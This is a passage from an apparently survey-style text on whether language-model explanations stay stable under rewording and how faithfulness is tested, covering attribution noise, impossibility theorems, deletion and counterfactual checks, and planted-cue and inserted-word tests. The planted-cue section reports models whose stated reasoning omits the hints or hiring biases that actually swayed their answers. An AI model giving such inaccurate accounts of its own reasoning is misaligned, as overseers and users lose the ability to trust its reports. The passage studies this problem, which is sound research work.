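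Questions with missing words are strange input, and the model may handle them less consistently than the intact question. The experiment is therefore good evidence that explanations calculated from masked text can change while the answer stays the same, but weaker evidence that the model solved the intact question in a different way.

### Variation from the explaining procedure

An experimenter can isolate the variation caused by the explanation procedure by rerunning it on the same model and prompt. If the model's outputs are reproducible, any difference between two runs of LIME comes from the random choice of deleted words. The experimenter can then fix that choice and vary the other settings one at a time. In the earlier film review example, changing LIME's weights alone moved the score of "not" from 0.2 to nearly 0.6.

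Random deletions also complicate comparisons between two prompts. If LIME deletes different random sets of words under the two wordings, the scores may differ for that reason alone, so the experimenter should delete the same sets both times. Our review has only five words and therefore 32 subsets, so one could run them all and have no sampling noise.

Apparent instability can also depend on whether the experimenter deletes words or replaces them with a neutral marker. For example, "bad" might keep its high score across two wordings of the question with deletion but not with the marker. A report should then include both results.

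Typos make scores hard to compare because they can change the tokens being scored. "Bad" might be one token and "bda" two, so the two lists of scores would have different lengths. Qin and colleagues scored whole words because tokenizers also differ between models. Llama 2 splits "Elements" into "Element" and "s", while Qwen 3 treats it as one token. Removing all of a word's tokens together makes the lists comparable, although the typo still changes the model's input.

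A self-explanation is written by the model, so the experimenter has no separate procedure to rerun and can only draw new samples of the text, which can vary considerably. *Brittlebench* has only one run per edited question, so its estimates of prompt sensitivity include any run-to-run noise. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that 10% to 34% of output variance arises within a model when the prompt is unchanged. With one reply per prompt, an analyst would attribute some of that noise to the prompt. The share may well differ for explanations, since creative tasks leave more room for variety than a question about a label.

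### How asking for an explanation changes the answer

Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, had three open models answer a housing survey in the role of American residents. Each prompt included the resident's political party and whether they rented or owned their home. The questions were whether the resident would support affordable housing an eighth of a mile or two miles away, and how they would vote on it.

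The researchers ran 90 matched sets of prompts in three formats: the choice alone, the choice followed by a brief explanation, and a brief explanation followed by the choice. With four main questions in each set, this gave 360 comparisons for each format that included an explanation. The table gives the share of choices that differed from the choice-only run:

| Model | Explanation first | Choice first |
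|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 20.6% | 3.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 29.7% | 20.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3% | 1.4% |

Between one-fifth and more than one-third of the choices changed when the models were asked for the explanation first. Some of these changes must be due to chance, because Cai and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and did not repeat the choice-only run. The choice-first column gives a rough upper limit on the changes due to chance, since those runs also used fresh samples. For Qwen and Gemma, this limit is so low that the request to explain first must have caused most of the changes. For Phi-4, chance could explain about two-thirds of them.

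Phi-4's average score also hides changes in its individual choices. The average moved by only 0.011 on a four-point scale because 15.3% of the choices became less supportive and 14.4% became more supportive.

The stated reasons also depended on the order. When the explanation came first, Qwen's explanations mentioned distance 32 percentage points more often, Phi-4's 34 points and Gemma's 14 points. The choices also changed, so some of the new reasons may have suited the new choices.

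*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) found that the effect depends on the type of model. Ge and colleagues gave 20 models pairs of options, such as an 80% chance of 5,000 or a certain 3,500. The first is worth 4,000 on average, so a model that maximised its expected payoff would take it. The prompts asked for the choice alone, the choice with one brief sentence of explanation, or the choice with a brief mathematical explanation. Ge and colleagues ran each prompt ten times so they could estimate how much the choices varied by chance.

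Asking for an explanation had more effect on conversational models than on most reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length. Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most conversational models towards the choices with the higher expected payoff. Asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them part of the way back, which is surprising because expected payoff is calculated with arithmetic. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved away from the higher payoffs with either request.

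Training a model to reason doesn't guarantee that asking for an explanation will leave its choices unchanged. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 made nearly the same choices either way, perhaps because they already reason before they answer, so a request for a sentence of explanation adds little. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, another reasoning model, behaved like the conversational models, and two open reasoning models changed their choices when asked for mathematics.

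Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control whether the models explained before or after choosing. The housing results suggest that the order matters a great deal.

### Repeat, reword and re-ask

One experiment can keep these influences apart. Suppose the model labels a film review and then, when asked, scores each word from 0 to 1 for its contribution to the label. The experimenter collects four kinds of run:

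1. Answer only. Submit the review several times without mentioning explanations, and record how often the label changes by chance.
2. Repeat. Take one answer, ask for the scores, and do this several times with every word of the prompt and the answer unchanged.
3. Reword. Paraphrase the original question, let the model answer again, and ask for the scores in the same words as before. Report the cases where the label changed separately.
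4. Re-ask. Restore the original question and answer, and reword only the request for the scores.

If the request comes before the answer, as with a chain of thought, the experimenter should also compare the labels with those from the answer-only runs. If they differ more than chance would explain, the request affected the answer.

To see how the comparisons separate the influences, write the score that the model gives to "not" as

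*s* = μ + *a* + *b* + *c* + *e*

where μ is the average score, *a* is the effect of the question's wording, *b* is the effect of the request's wording, *c* is the extra effect of a particular combination of the two, and *e* is the variation from run to run. Suppose their variances are 0.03, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.05 for *a*, *b*, *c* and *e*. These numbers are invented. If the effects are independent, the expected squared difference between two scores is twice the sum of the variances of whatever changed:

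| Comparison | What changes | Expected squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | The run | 2 × 0.05 = 0.10 |
| Reword | The question and the run | 2 × (0.03 + 0.01 + 0.05) = 0.18 |
| Re-ask | The request and the run | 2 × (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.05) = 0.14 |

Rewording only the question would produce an average squared difference of 0.18, but 0.10 of that would appear even if the same prompt were repeated. Subtracting that 0.10 leaves 0.08 for the question, and the same subtraction leaves 0.04 for the request.

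Each of those remainders still includes *c*. To estimate *c* separately, the experimenter must combine every question wording with every request wording. Four wordings of each, with five runs per combination, give 80 explanations per review. Sadrieh found that the effect of a wording depends heavily on the example, so the experimenter should calculate the variances for each review before averaging over reviews.

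Researchers already do something similar for answers. Romanou and colleagues divide the variance in correctness into a part due to the question's difficulty and a part due to its wording. Wording accounted for more than a quarter of the variance in the commercial models and about half in most of the open ones. They call these figures upper bounds because they did not repeat their runs. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of a model's uncertainty comes from its sensitivity to wording. Sampling answers across several paraphrases also gave better estimates of the model's confidence than relying on one wording, which is a reason to use more than one paraphrase here too.

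Repeating an attribution method means running it again with a new random set of deletions. The re-ask comparison does not apply, because the software calculates the scores without asking the model for an explanation.

When the model writes its own explanation, the design can't show whether a change in the scores arose when the model chose the label or when it wrote the explanation. The reworded question is still in the context when the model scores the words, so it can affect the scores even if the model reached the label in the same way as before. Calculating attribution scores for the label under both wordings may help. If those scores stay the same while the model's own scores change, the change more likely arose when the model wrote the explanation.

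## What theory says about unstable explanations

Researchers often treat an explanation that changes under a harmless edit as unfaithful. For example, *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) lists similar explanations for similar inputs among the requirements of faithfulness. The argument runs as follows:

1. The two prompts mean the same thing.
2. The model gives the same answer to both.
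3. So the model reached its answer in the same way both times.
4. A faithful explanation describes how the model reached its answer, so two faithful explanations would be alike.
5. These two explanations differ, so at least one of them is unfaithful.

Even if every step holds, the argument doesn't identify which explanation is false. It also can't show that a method is faithful, only that it isn't. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that one bad pair of explanations is enough to refute a claim of faithfulness, while proving the claim could mean checking every possible input. They found that much of the literature relies on the assumption in step 3, and they left the question of whether it is true to later work.

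### The same answer by another route

Suppose a model labels the review "The film was not bad" positive, and still does so when the wording is changed to "The film was decent". It may have reached the first label by using "not" to reverse "bad", and the second from "decent" alone. If so, faithful explanations of the two labels would differ. "The wording is mildly favourable" would fit both reviews, but only because it leaves out how the model handled the words.

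*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) makes this objection to attacks such as ExplainFooler, which keep only the label fixed. Matching labels are weak evidence of matching reasoning because a classifier has only a few possible outputs. With two labels, a model that chose at random would give two inputs the same label half the time.

To show that a model can reach the same label by a different route, Ju and colleagues built one that partly reveals its route. One network, the extractor, selects about 20% of the words in a sentence from a film review, and a second network labels the sentence using only those words. The researchers then searched for synonym swaps that kept the label but changed the extractor's selection as much as possible, counting a synonym as the same word. When they swapped 10% of the words, the extractor chose an entirely different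 set in 31.8% of the sentences. When they swapped 20%, it did so in 50.5%. Because the second network receives only the selected words, a faithful explanation of its label in these cases would have to cite different words after the swaps.

These are worst cases found by a search, so they don't show how often an ordinary paraphrase has this effect. The 20% limit also means that when a sentence contains several favourable words, the extractor may have to choose among them and may replace one with another, whereas an ordinary model could use them all. Still, the experiment shows that the same meaning and the same label don't guarantee the same reasoning. The weaker claim that models usually reason alike on paraphrases needs evidence about the particular model.

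Ju and colleagues suggest making stability tests fairer by training the model to withstand adversarial edits and by excluding answers given with low confidence. Neither method fully solves the problem, because training produces a different model from the one people wanted to understand, and a model can be equally confident about "not bad" and "decent" while processing them differently.

### What survives of the argument

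The objection applies only if the computation may have changed. Suppose a model has labelled the review, and someone asks "why?" in one copy of the conversation and "explain your answer" in another. In the transformers behind most chatbots, later tokens cannot change the values already computed for earlier ones, so the computation that produced the label is the same in both copies. If one explanation is that "not" decided the label and the other is that the model ignored "not", at least one is false. Rewording the request for an explanation is therefore a better test of faithfulness than rewording the original question.

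Different explanations show that at least one is wrong only if they contradict each other. A rationale that cites "not" and one that cites "bad" may both be true but incomplete. The occlusion score of 0.6 for "not" doesn't contradict its Shapley value of 0.2, because the two methods measure different quantities. Two runs of LIME with the same settings do conflict if their scores differ, since both estimate the same quantity.

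*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) gives a mathematical version of this reply. It defines infidelity as how badly an explanation's scores predict the change in a model's output when someone alters the input. If the scores vary much more than the model does across a small neighbourhood of inputs, the worst infidelity in that neighbourhood has a lower bound that depends on the difference between the two variations. By this measure, a hidden change in how the model reaches its output does not justify unstable scores unless it also changes how the output responds to alterations.

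An unstable explanation may be true but of little use. Suppose a lender's model refuses an application because of low income, but would have refused it because of the postcode if the applicant had written "flat" instead of "apartment". "Low income" is a true explanation of the refusal, but the applicant can't rely on it when preparing the next application.

Making explanations more stable can make them less faithful, as when a model gives the same answer to every "why?". But *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) cites a proof that, under some assumptions, smoothing an explanation makes it more faithful. Smoothing reduces the effect of outliers among nearby inputs.

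### One ranking for many models

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated. They define the three properties as follows:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attribution for the first is higher.
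- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model in the class.
- It is complete if it decides the order of every pair of features, with no ties.

Caraker and colleagues give the example of a credit model that uses both income and debt-to-income ratio. Either feature can partly stand in for the other, so retraining from a different random seed can change which one the model relies on more. Their proof assumes what they call the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features in a correlated group, some model in the class gives the first a higher attribution and another gives the second a higher one.

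1. Take a model A that gives income the higher attribution and a model B that gives it to the debt ratio.
2. A complete ranking must put one of the two first. Suppose it is income.
3. A stable ranking then puts income first for model B as well.
4. But a ranking faithful to B must put the debt ratio first, which is a contradiction. If the ranking had put the debt ratio first, model A would give the same contradiction.

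The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from the definition of stability. If two models rely on different features, one ranking cannot describe both. Here instability results from describing each model faithfully, so the theorem does not support inferring that an unstable explanation is unfaithful.

The conflict is common in practice. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated features had the opposite order of importance in more than 10% of the models from the order in the rest. They recommend averaging SHAP values over 25 or more retrained models and reporting ties. The average describes what such models tend to rely on, but someone refused a loan wants to know what the model used in their case relied on.

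The theorem compares retrained models and does not cover rewording a prompt. Caraker and colleagues also tested DistilBERT, a small language model. They made ten copies with random noise added to the attention weights and ranked the words of ten sentences by the attention each word received. "Not" and "bad" changed order at a rate of 40%. Of 59 pairs of neighbouring tokens, 88% had rates above 10%. When they instead fine-tuned the model from five random seeds, only 14.5% of pairs had rates that high. The rate for "not" and "bad" was again 40%, but with five models this could mean that only one or two disagreed with the rest.

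Caraker and colleagues call these results preliminary and not a formal extension of the theorem, partly because attention weights don't satisfy one of the assumptions in their wider theory. They also gave every copy of DistilBERT the same sentences, so the data are more relevant to a company updating its chatbot than to a user rephrasing a question.

One could adapt the proof to prompts by treating the model with each wording of the question as a separate function of the review. If "not" outranks "bad" under one wording and "bad" outranks "not" under another, no single ranking is faithful to both. But the argument about retraining gives no reason to expect the order to change, so an experiment would have to show that it does. Even then, one could conclude only that a faithful ranking has to change with the wording.

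### One explanation for many versions of a text

Zhang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations*, study methods that remove parts of the input, such as LIME and SHAP. They treat an explanation as a simple function *g*, such as a weighted sum, that stands in for the model *f*. They call *g* efficient on a version of the text if it matches *f*'s output there, and a method consistent if it returns the same *g* for every version.

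The probabilities invented earlier for the film review illustrate the conflict. For the full review, SHAP starts from 0.5 and adds 0.2 for "not" and 0.0 for "bad", which gives the correct output of 0.7. For the shortened text "The film was not", SHAP again starts from 0.5 but adds −0.2 for "not", which gives the correct output of 0.3. The score for "not" has changed sign, although the model is the same. Applying the first explanation to the shortened text would give 0.7 instead of 0.3.

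This conflict is unavoidable when *f* is too complex to count as interpretable. If a method is consistent, it returns one simple function *g* for all versions. If *g* were also efficient on every version, it would equal *f* everywhere, so *f* would be simple too. A method that returns only interpretable functions must therefore either change its explanation between versions or get some outputs wrong.

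In a medical example from Zhang and colleagues, an AI system recommends 4 units of insulin for a patient with three positive tests, A, B and C, and gives the tests weights of 1, 1 and 2. A doctor would then expect it to recommend 2 units for a patient with only A and B positive. The system might instead recommend 3 and give each test a weight of 1.5. In both cases the weights add up to the recommended dose, but the first explanation would have misled the doctor about the second patient.

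The theorem depends on which functions count as interpretable. One extra term for the pair of words makes the film example work. If *n* is 1 when "not" is present and 0 otherwise, and *b* does the same for "bad", then

P("positive") = 0.5 − 0.2*n* − 0.4*b* + 0.8*nb*

matches all four probabilities. Zhang and colleagues' own methods fit terms like this for small groups of words. A long text has too many groups to list, since 50 words already form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. They also prove that allowing several explanations, each for some of the versions, doesn't remove the trade-off. The total error plus the total disagreement between the explanations can't be smaller than the error of the best single explanation.

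*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related limit, that scores for individual features can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It addresses this by scoring groups of features together.

The removal-based result doesn't cover paraphrases, because "The film was decent" is not a shortened version of "The film was not bad". The proof would work for any set of inputs, including ten paraphrases of a review. But if the model gives all ten exactly the same probability, a constant function matches every output and the conflict disappears. So the theorem cannot explain why an explanation changes when the output stays the same.

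### When a small edit should change the advice

In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) keep the model fixed and change the input, which is closer to editing a prompt. Recourse is a change within the user's power that would lead to a better decision. An attribution method provides recourse if its scores point towards such a change whenever one exists. It is robust if it is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the input changes the scores only slightly. They prove that for some continuous models, no attribution method can both provide recourse and be robust.

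One of their examples is a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. In a simplified version, let *x* be how much lighter the person is than the background. The website accepts the picture if *x*² is at least 1, and the user can change *x* by at most 1.

At *x* = 0.1, the user can reach 1 but not −1, so the advice must be to lighten the person. At *x* = −0.1, it must be to darken the person. The score is therefore positive just above zero and negative just below it. A continuous score would have to be zero at *x* = 0, giving no advice even though the user could succeed by going either way. A score that always gives correct advice therefore has to jump at zero.

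Fokkema and colleagues extend the result to counterfactual explanations. They also note that two methods, SmoothGrad and C-LIME, are provably robust. The theorem implies that these methods must fail to provide recourse for some models.

The theorem assumes numerical inputs that can change by arbitrarily small amounts, so it doesn't apply directly to words. It also shows only that some models can't have both properties, and others, including linear ones, can. But something similar can happen with text. If either deleting "not" or replacing "bad" with "good" would make the model label our review negative, a stray space might change which edit it suggests, even though both suggestions would be correct. Fokkema and colleagues propose returning a set of explanations in such cases, so a chatbot could list both edits.

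### What a score reveals about nearby inputs

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* whether a user can predict from attribution scores how the output will respond to a change in one feature. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from a baseline. (Caraker and colleagues use "complete" for a ranking without ties.) A method is linear if, for any model that is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score its own function would get.

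With a single feature, completeness alone determines the score. Suppose a model's approval probability is 0.3 at the baseline income of £20,000 and 0.5 for an applicant earning £40,000. The score for income must be 0.2. In one such model, the probability may still be rising at £40,000, while in another it may have peaked at £35,000 and started to fall. The score is the same in both, but a small raise would help the applicant only in the first model.

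The full theorem extends this to many features. For any score and any behaviour near the input, there is a model with both, because the model can take whatever shape is needed between that neighbourhood and the baseline. A rule that looks only at the scores therefore cannot beat random guessing across all such models. If it is at least 80% likely to report "rising" for every rising model, it is also at least 80% likely to report "rising" for some falling ones. (*The Attribution Impossibility* describes this result as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, which is wrong, since SHAP has both.)

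This is a worst-case result, and it might not hold for trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested small networks, not language models, on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods, including plain gradients and LIME, did much better on some of the tabular tasks but not on images.

The theorem also shows that two models can behave identically near an input and still get different scores. Whether a SHAP value changes is therefore weak evidence of whether the model's behaviour has changed. To apply this to prompts, we again have to treat the model with each wording as a separate function. But the functions that one chatbot can produce through rewording are a much narrower class than the theorem assumes, so its guarantee of failure doesn't carry over.

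Deleting words also differs from changing an income because a word is either present or absent, whereas the theorem assumes continuous inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend only to discrete inputs with more than a few values. If only one word can be removed, its Shapley value is exactly the effect of removing it. But the scores can mislead when as few as two words can be removed, as in the film review.

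Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question about the model and answering it by running the model on altered inputs. In their example, detecting whether a model responds to small changes in ten numerical features takes about 20,000 runs. With that many runs, the test gives no false alarms and detects more than 90% of the models that do respond. Many questions about a prompt are narrower. For example, a single occlusion run shows whether the label of "The film was not bad" depends on "not".

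## Tests that alter the text and watch the answer

Most explanations imply something about how the model would treat a different text. If "not" decided the label of "The film was not bad", removing "not" should change it. An experimenter can remove the word, run the model again in a new session and check whether the label changes. This doesn't require access to the model's internals, so most of these tests also work on closed commercial models.

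| Test | What the experimenter does | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Removes the words that the explanation calls important | The answer stays the same |
| Counterfactual | Submits the edited text that should change the answer | The answer stays the same |
| Planted cue | Adds a hint to the prompt | The answer follows the hint, but the explanation doesn't mention it |
| Inserted word | Adds an adjective or adverb to the text | The answer changes, but the explanation doesn't mention the word |
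| Corrupted chain | Cuts short, falsifies or blanks out the chain of thought | The answer stays the same |

### Deleting the words called important

*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support each label, introduced two measures for deletion tests. If *x* is the full text, *y* the model's answer and *r* the words that the explanation cites, then

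comprehensiveness = P(*y* | *x*) − P(*y* | *x* without *r*)

sufficiency = P(*y* | *x*) − P(*y* | *r* alone)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the cited words should make the answer less likely. Sufficiency should be close to zero, because the cited words alone should make the answer about as likely as the full text does.

The two measures can disagree. With the invented probabilities for the film review, and "The film was" always left in place, an explanation that cites only "not" has a comprehensiveness of 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 and a sufficiency of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. One that cites both "not" and "bad" has a comprehensiveness of only 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, but a perfect sufficiency of zero. Someone who looked only at comprehensiveness would prefer the first explanation, even though it leaves out half of the phrase. Longer lists of words also have an unfair advantage, since citing the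 entire text guarantees perfect sufficiency, so experimenters usually fix the number of words.

Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, used a simpler score, the share of answers that change when the cited words are masked. They found that the test can fail for reasons unrelated to the explanation. They masked every word of the input on two datasets, one about whether a sentence follows from another and one about whether evidence supports a claim. Fewer than 2% of the answers from Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B changed, so no list of words could have passed the test. On the first dataset, Llama 2 answered "entailment" more than 80% of the time whatever the sentences were.

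Fayyaz and colleagues then fine-tuned the models until they could do the tasks, and repeated the test. On the sentence pairs, masking the words with the highest gradient scores changed 45% to 50% of three models' answers. Masking the words the models named changed 16% to 33%, and masking random words changed 27% to 28%. Two of the three models therefore did worse than chance at naming the words they depended on. Part of the gap may come from the models' failure to follow instructions. They sometimes listed too few words, or words that weren't in the text, which left less to mask.

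Fine-tuning also produces a different model from the one people use. On about 100 short biographies of medical staff, the models were accurate without fine-tuning, and the results were mixed. Llama 3 8B's own lists changed 37% of its answers, compared with 22% to 29% for the three attribution methods. For Mistral and Llama 2, attribution changed more answers than the models' own lists did.

### Holding a model to its own claims

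Madsen and colleagues extended the idea to several forms of self-explanation, with what they call a self-consistency check. It takes three separate sessions:

1. The model classifies the text as positive, negative, neutral or unknown.
2. The model writes an explanation, such as a counterfactual, a list of important words or a redacted copy.
3. The model classifies the altered text, with the same prompt as in the first session.

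A counterfactual passes if the model gives the altered text the intended label, while a list or a redaction passes if the model can no longer identify the sentiment.

Which explanations passed depended on the task and the model. On film reviews, Llama 2 70B's counterfactuals generally passed and its lists of important words generally failed. On simple puzzles about where a person is, the reverse was true. For film reviews, Mistral's best explanations were lists of words, and Falcon 40B's were redactions. The length of the texts may account for some of this. A puzzle has about two relevant words, whereas a long review can praise a film in a dozen places. If a model lists six of them and those six are removed, it will still recognise the sentiment from the other six, so its list is incomplete even though every word on it may have mattered.

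Madsen and colleagues tested only explanations of correct answers, for a good reason. If a model mistook a favourable review for a negative one and then had to write a negative version, it could return the review unchanged and pass. But this means the results don't cover explanations of mistakes, which a developer looking for a fault would need.

### Counterfactuals that are true but useless

A counterfactual can pass the check and still explain very little. "The film was an insult to everyone who paid to see it" would certainly change our review's label, but it doesn't show what the original label depended on. Only a small edit can show that, and in ordinary text nobody knows what the smallest successful edit would have been.

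In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested models on problems with few enough possible cases to try them all. The models had to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 from their age and education, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million from its area and numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and whether a patient had heart disease from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. Each dataset contained every combination of the permitted values, between 1,600 and 1,936 cases. Running each model on all of them showed exactly where its answers changed.

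They measured the size of an edit with Gower's distance, which averages the change in each feature as a fraction of that feature's range:

*d*(*z*, *z*′) = (1/*n*) Σ |*z*ᵢ − *z*′ᵢ| / rangeᵢ

The number of bedrooms ranges from 1 to 5, so adding one changes that feature by ¼ of its range. Averaged over the house's four features, the edit has a distance of ¼ × ¼ ≈ 0.06. The excess distance of a successful counterfactual is its distance from the original minus the distance from the original to the nearest case with the opposite answer, so the ideal value is zero.

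When Mayne and colleagues simply asked for a counterfactual, the seven models nearly always produced one that changed their answer. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time on all three datasets, but its average excess distance was 0.16 for incomes, 0.42 for houses and 0.50 for heart disease, where 1 is the full width of the dataset. In 46% of the cases where it had to make a house expensive, it proposed the largest house available, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. On average across models and datasets, only 2.9% of the counterfactuals made the smallest change that would have worked.

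When the prompt asked for the smallest edit that would work, the models often made edits too small to change the answer. The average success rate on the income data fell from 97% to 36%. The edits that worked were very close to the smallest possible, with an excess distance of 0.01 to 0.02 for o3, but o3 succeeded only about 40% of the time. If a model told a doctor "I would have predicted low risk at a blood pressure of 110", the statement would often be false.

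Mayne and colleagues ruled out several innocent explanations:

- Noise in the answers was not the main cause. They reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of the failed counterfactuals failed under every wording.
- Arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle for the reasoning models. In a multiple-choice test, o3 always picked the case with the smallest Gower's distance. The models without reasoning training managed only 58% to 72%, so it may have held them back.
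- The wording of the request made little difference. Twenty versions of each request gave Llama similar average results on house prices. These averages don't show whether the individual counterfactuals stayed the same.

They suspect that the models don't try to predict their own answers. In 30 chains of thought from a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, they found no explicit attempt to do so, and the model often wrote about the decision boundary as if it belonged to some other system. Telling the model to predict its own answer before settling on an edit raised the success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%. This evidence is only suggestive, because a chain of thought may leave out some of what the network computes. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier.

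More capable models were not clearly better at this task. By contrast, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* found that success rose steeply with model size, but it did not have the smallest possible edit for comparison, so it could not separate informative successes from trivial ones.

Failed counterfactuals are easy to filter out. Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, had models propose several counterfactuals at a high temperature, ran each through the model again and kept one that changed the answer. On average this was 16 times faster than SHAP. The rerun confirms that the statement the user gets about the model's behaviour is true, and the model's knowledge of itself only shortens the search.

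### Planted cues

Deletion and counterfactual tests check the causes an explanation mentions, while a planted cue tests whether it leaves one out. In the best-known test of this kind, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 to answer multiple-choice questions using a chain of thought, and added a cue that had nothing to do with the right answer. In one version, the user suggested an answer. In another, the correct option in all the worked examples was (A).

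With the film review, the experimenter would first ask for the label and get "positive", then ask again with the words "I think it's negative, but what do you think?" added. If the model now answers "negative" and its chain of thought gives only the reason that "not bad" is faint praise, the explanation fails because it omits the cue. If the answer doesn't change, the cue had no visible effect, so omitting it doesn't count as a failure.

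Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the design to newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Other researchers have replaced the artificial hint with facts that might actually bias a decision. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of eight models that made decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. Comparing pairs of cases that differed in one respect revealed biases that the models' explanations didn't mention. Some were familiar biases, such as those involving gender, race and religion, but the formality of an applicant's writing also affected decisions.

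Matton and colleagues (2025) found something similar when models chose between two candidates for a nursing job. The models consistently preferred the woman, even after the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, but their explanations cited only qualifications. The researchers used such experiments to build a score that measures the correlation between how much each concept in a question affects the answer and how much the explanation implies it does.

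McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, used this score to test whether faithfulness depends on the prompting strategy. For GPT-4.1 mini on questions about social stereotypes, the score was 0.61 with a zero-shot prompt and 0.25 when the model wrote its reasoning first and then gave a separate answer. They conclude that prompting has a strong influence. But they had only 20 test questions per dataset, and the 90% confidence intervals for these two scores overlap (0.32 to 0.91 and −0.06 to 0.54). This was also the largest difference between any two prompts for any model. The effect may be real, but the experiment was too small to establish it.

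In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) object that a model may not recognise the cue that changed its answer, and so shouldn't be expected to report it. But a user who reads that "not bad" is faint praise has still received a false account of why the label changed.

Judges disagree about whether a passing reference to the user's opinion counts as mentioning the cue. The experimenter also needs repeat runs without the cue, since some answers would have changed anyway. If a developer shows only a summary of the chain of thought, the summary may have left out a cue that the full version mentioned.

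### Inserted words

Atanasova and colleagues (2023) devised a test that doesn't require a meaningful hint. They added a word to the text and, if the answer changed, checked whether the new explanation mentioned that word. The score is the share of answer-changing words that appear in the explanation.

Siegel and colleagues ran a version of this test on 75 models from 13 families and presented the results at the ICLR conference in 2026. Most of the models were open ones with 500 million to 72 billion parameters. They inserted random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs, kept only the 5% of insertions that another model judged most natural, and tested 20,000 insertions on each of three datasets.

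In one case, Qwen 2.5 72B had to say whether the sentence "An older man is outdoors" followed from a description of a man sweeping the ground while someone else enters a building. It was 99.8% confident that the description didn't settle the question. When the researchers described the building as "greyish", the model became 93.8% confident that the man was outdoors. It explained that sweeping the ground implies being outside, and didn't mention the colour. A person would be unlikely to guess that "greyish" mattered, so one has to run the model on the altered text to find out.

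The original score has an obvious loophole. A model that repeats the whole text in every explanation mentions every inserted word and scores 100%. An earlier paper by Siegel and others therefore proposed the correlational counterfactual test, or CCT:

CCT = corr(*E*, *I*)

Here *E* is 1 if the explanation mentions the inserted word and 0 if it doesn't. *I* is half the sum of the absolute changes in the model's probabilities over all the labels. For "greyish", *I* is 0.94 and *E* is 0. A model no longer gains by mentioning everything, because its mentions then carry no information about which words mattered.

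The new study also includes a version that records only whether the top label changed, so it works without access to probabilities. This simpler test accounted for 92% of the variance in the CCT. It can be written in terms of three quantities: *T*, the share of answer-changing words that the explanations mention; *F*, the share of harmless words that they mention; and *k*, the ratio of answer-changing words to harmless ones.

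φ = √*k* (*T* − *F*) / √[(*kT* + *F*)(*k*(1 − *T*) + 1 − *F*)]

The formula reveals a weakness, because *k* depends on which words the experimenter happens to insert. Random words rarely change an answer. On one dataset they changed only 1.4% of Qwen's. The table compares two invented styles of explanation, at that rate and at a rate of one in two:

| Style | *T* | *F* | φ if 1.4% change the answer | φ if half do |
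|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 80% | 20% | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| Short | 30% | 2% | 0.22 | 0.38 |

The short explanations score higher when answer-changing words are rare, and the long ones score higher when they are common, even though neither style has changed. Siegel and colleagues saw this bias in practice when asking Qwen for concise explanations seemed to make it more faithful.

Their remedy is F-AUROC. They ask each model for explanations under five length instructions, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive" and one with no instruction, then plot *T* against *F* for each and take the area under the curve. A score of 0.5 means mentions are unrelated to importance, and 1 is perfect. Within each family, larger models scored higher, and scores on every measure rose with task accuracy.

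That is the broadest evidence that self-explanations improve as models do, but it comes from easy common-sense questions. Siegel and colleagues point out that on such questions an accurate model's real reasons are probably also good ones, so a plausible explanation can be faithful too. The trend may not hold where the two conflict, as they could for a lender's model that relies on postcodes. Counting mentions is also a crude measure, because an explanation that said "the colour of the greyish building is irrelevant" would pass, although it denies the influence that the test found.

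### Corrupted chains of thought

A chain of thought comes before the answer, so an experimenter can tamper with the chain itself. Lanham and colleagues introduced four ways of doing so in 2023, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*:

- Early answering: cut the chain short and ask for the answer at once.
- Adding mistakes: put an error into one step and let the model continue from there.
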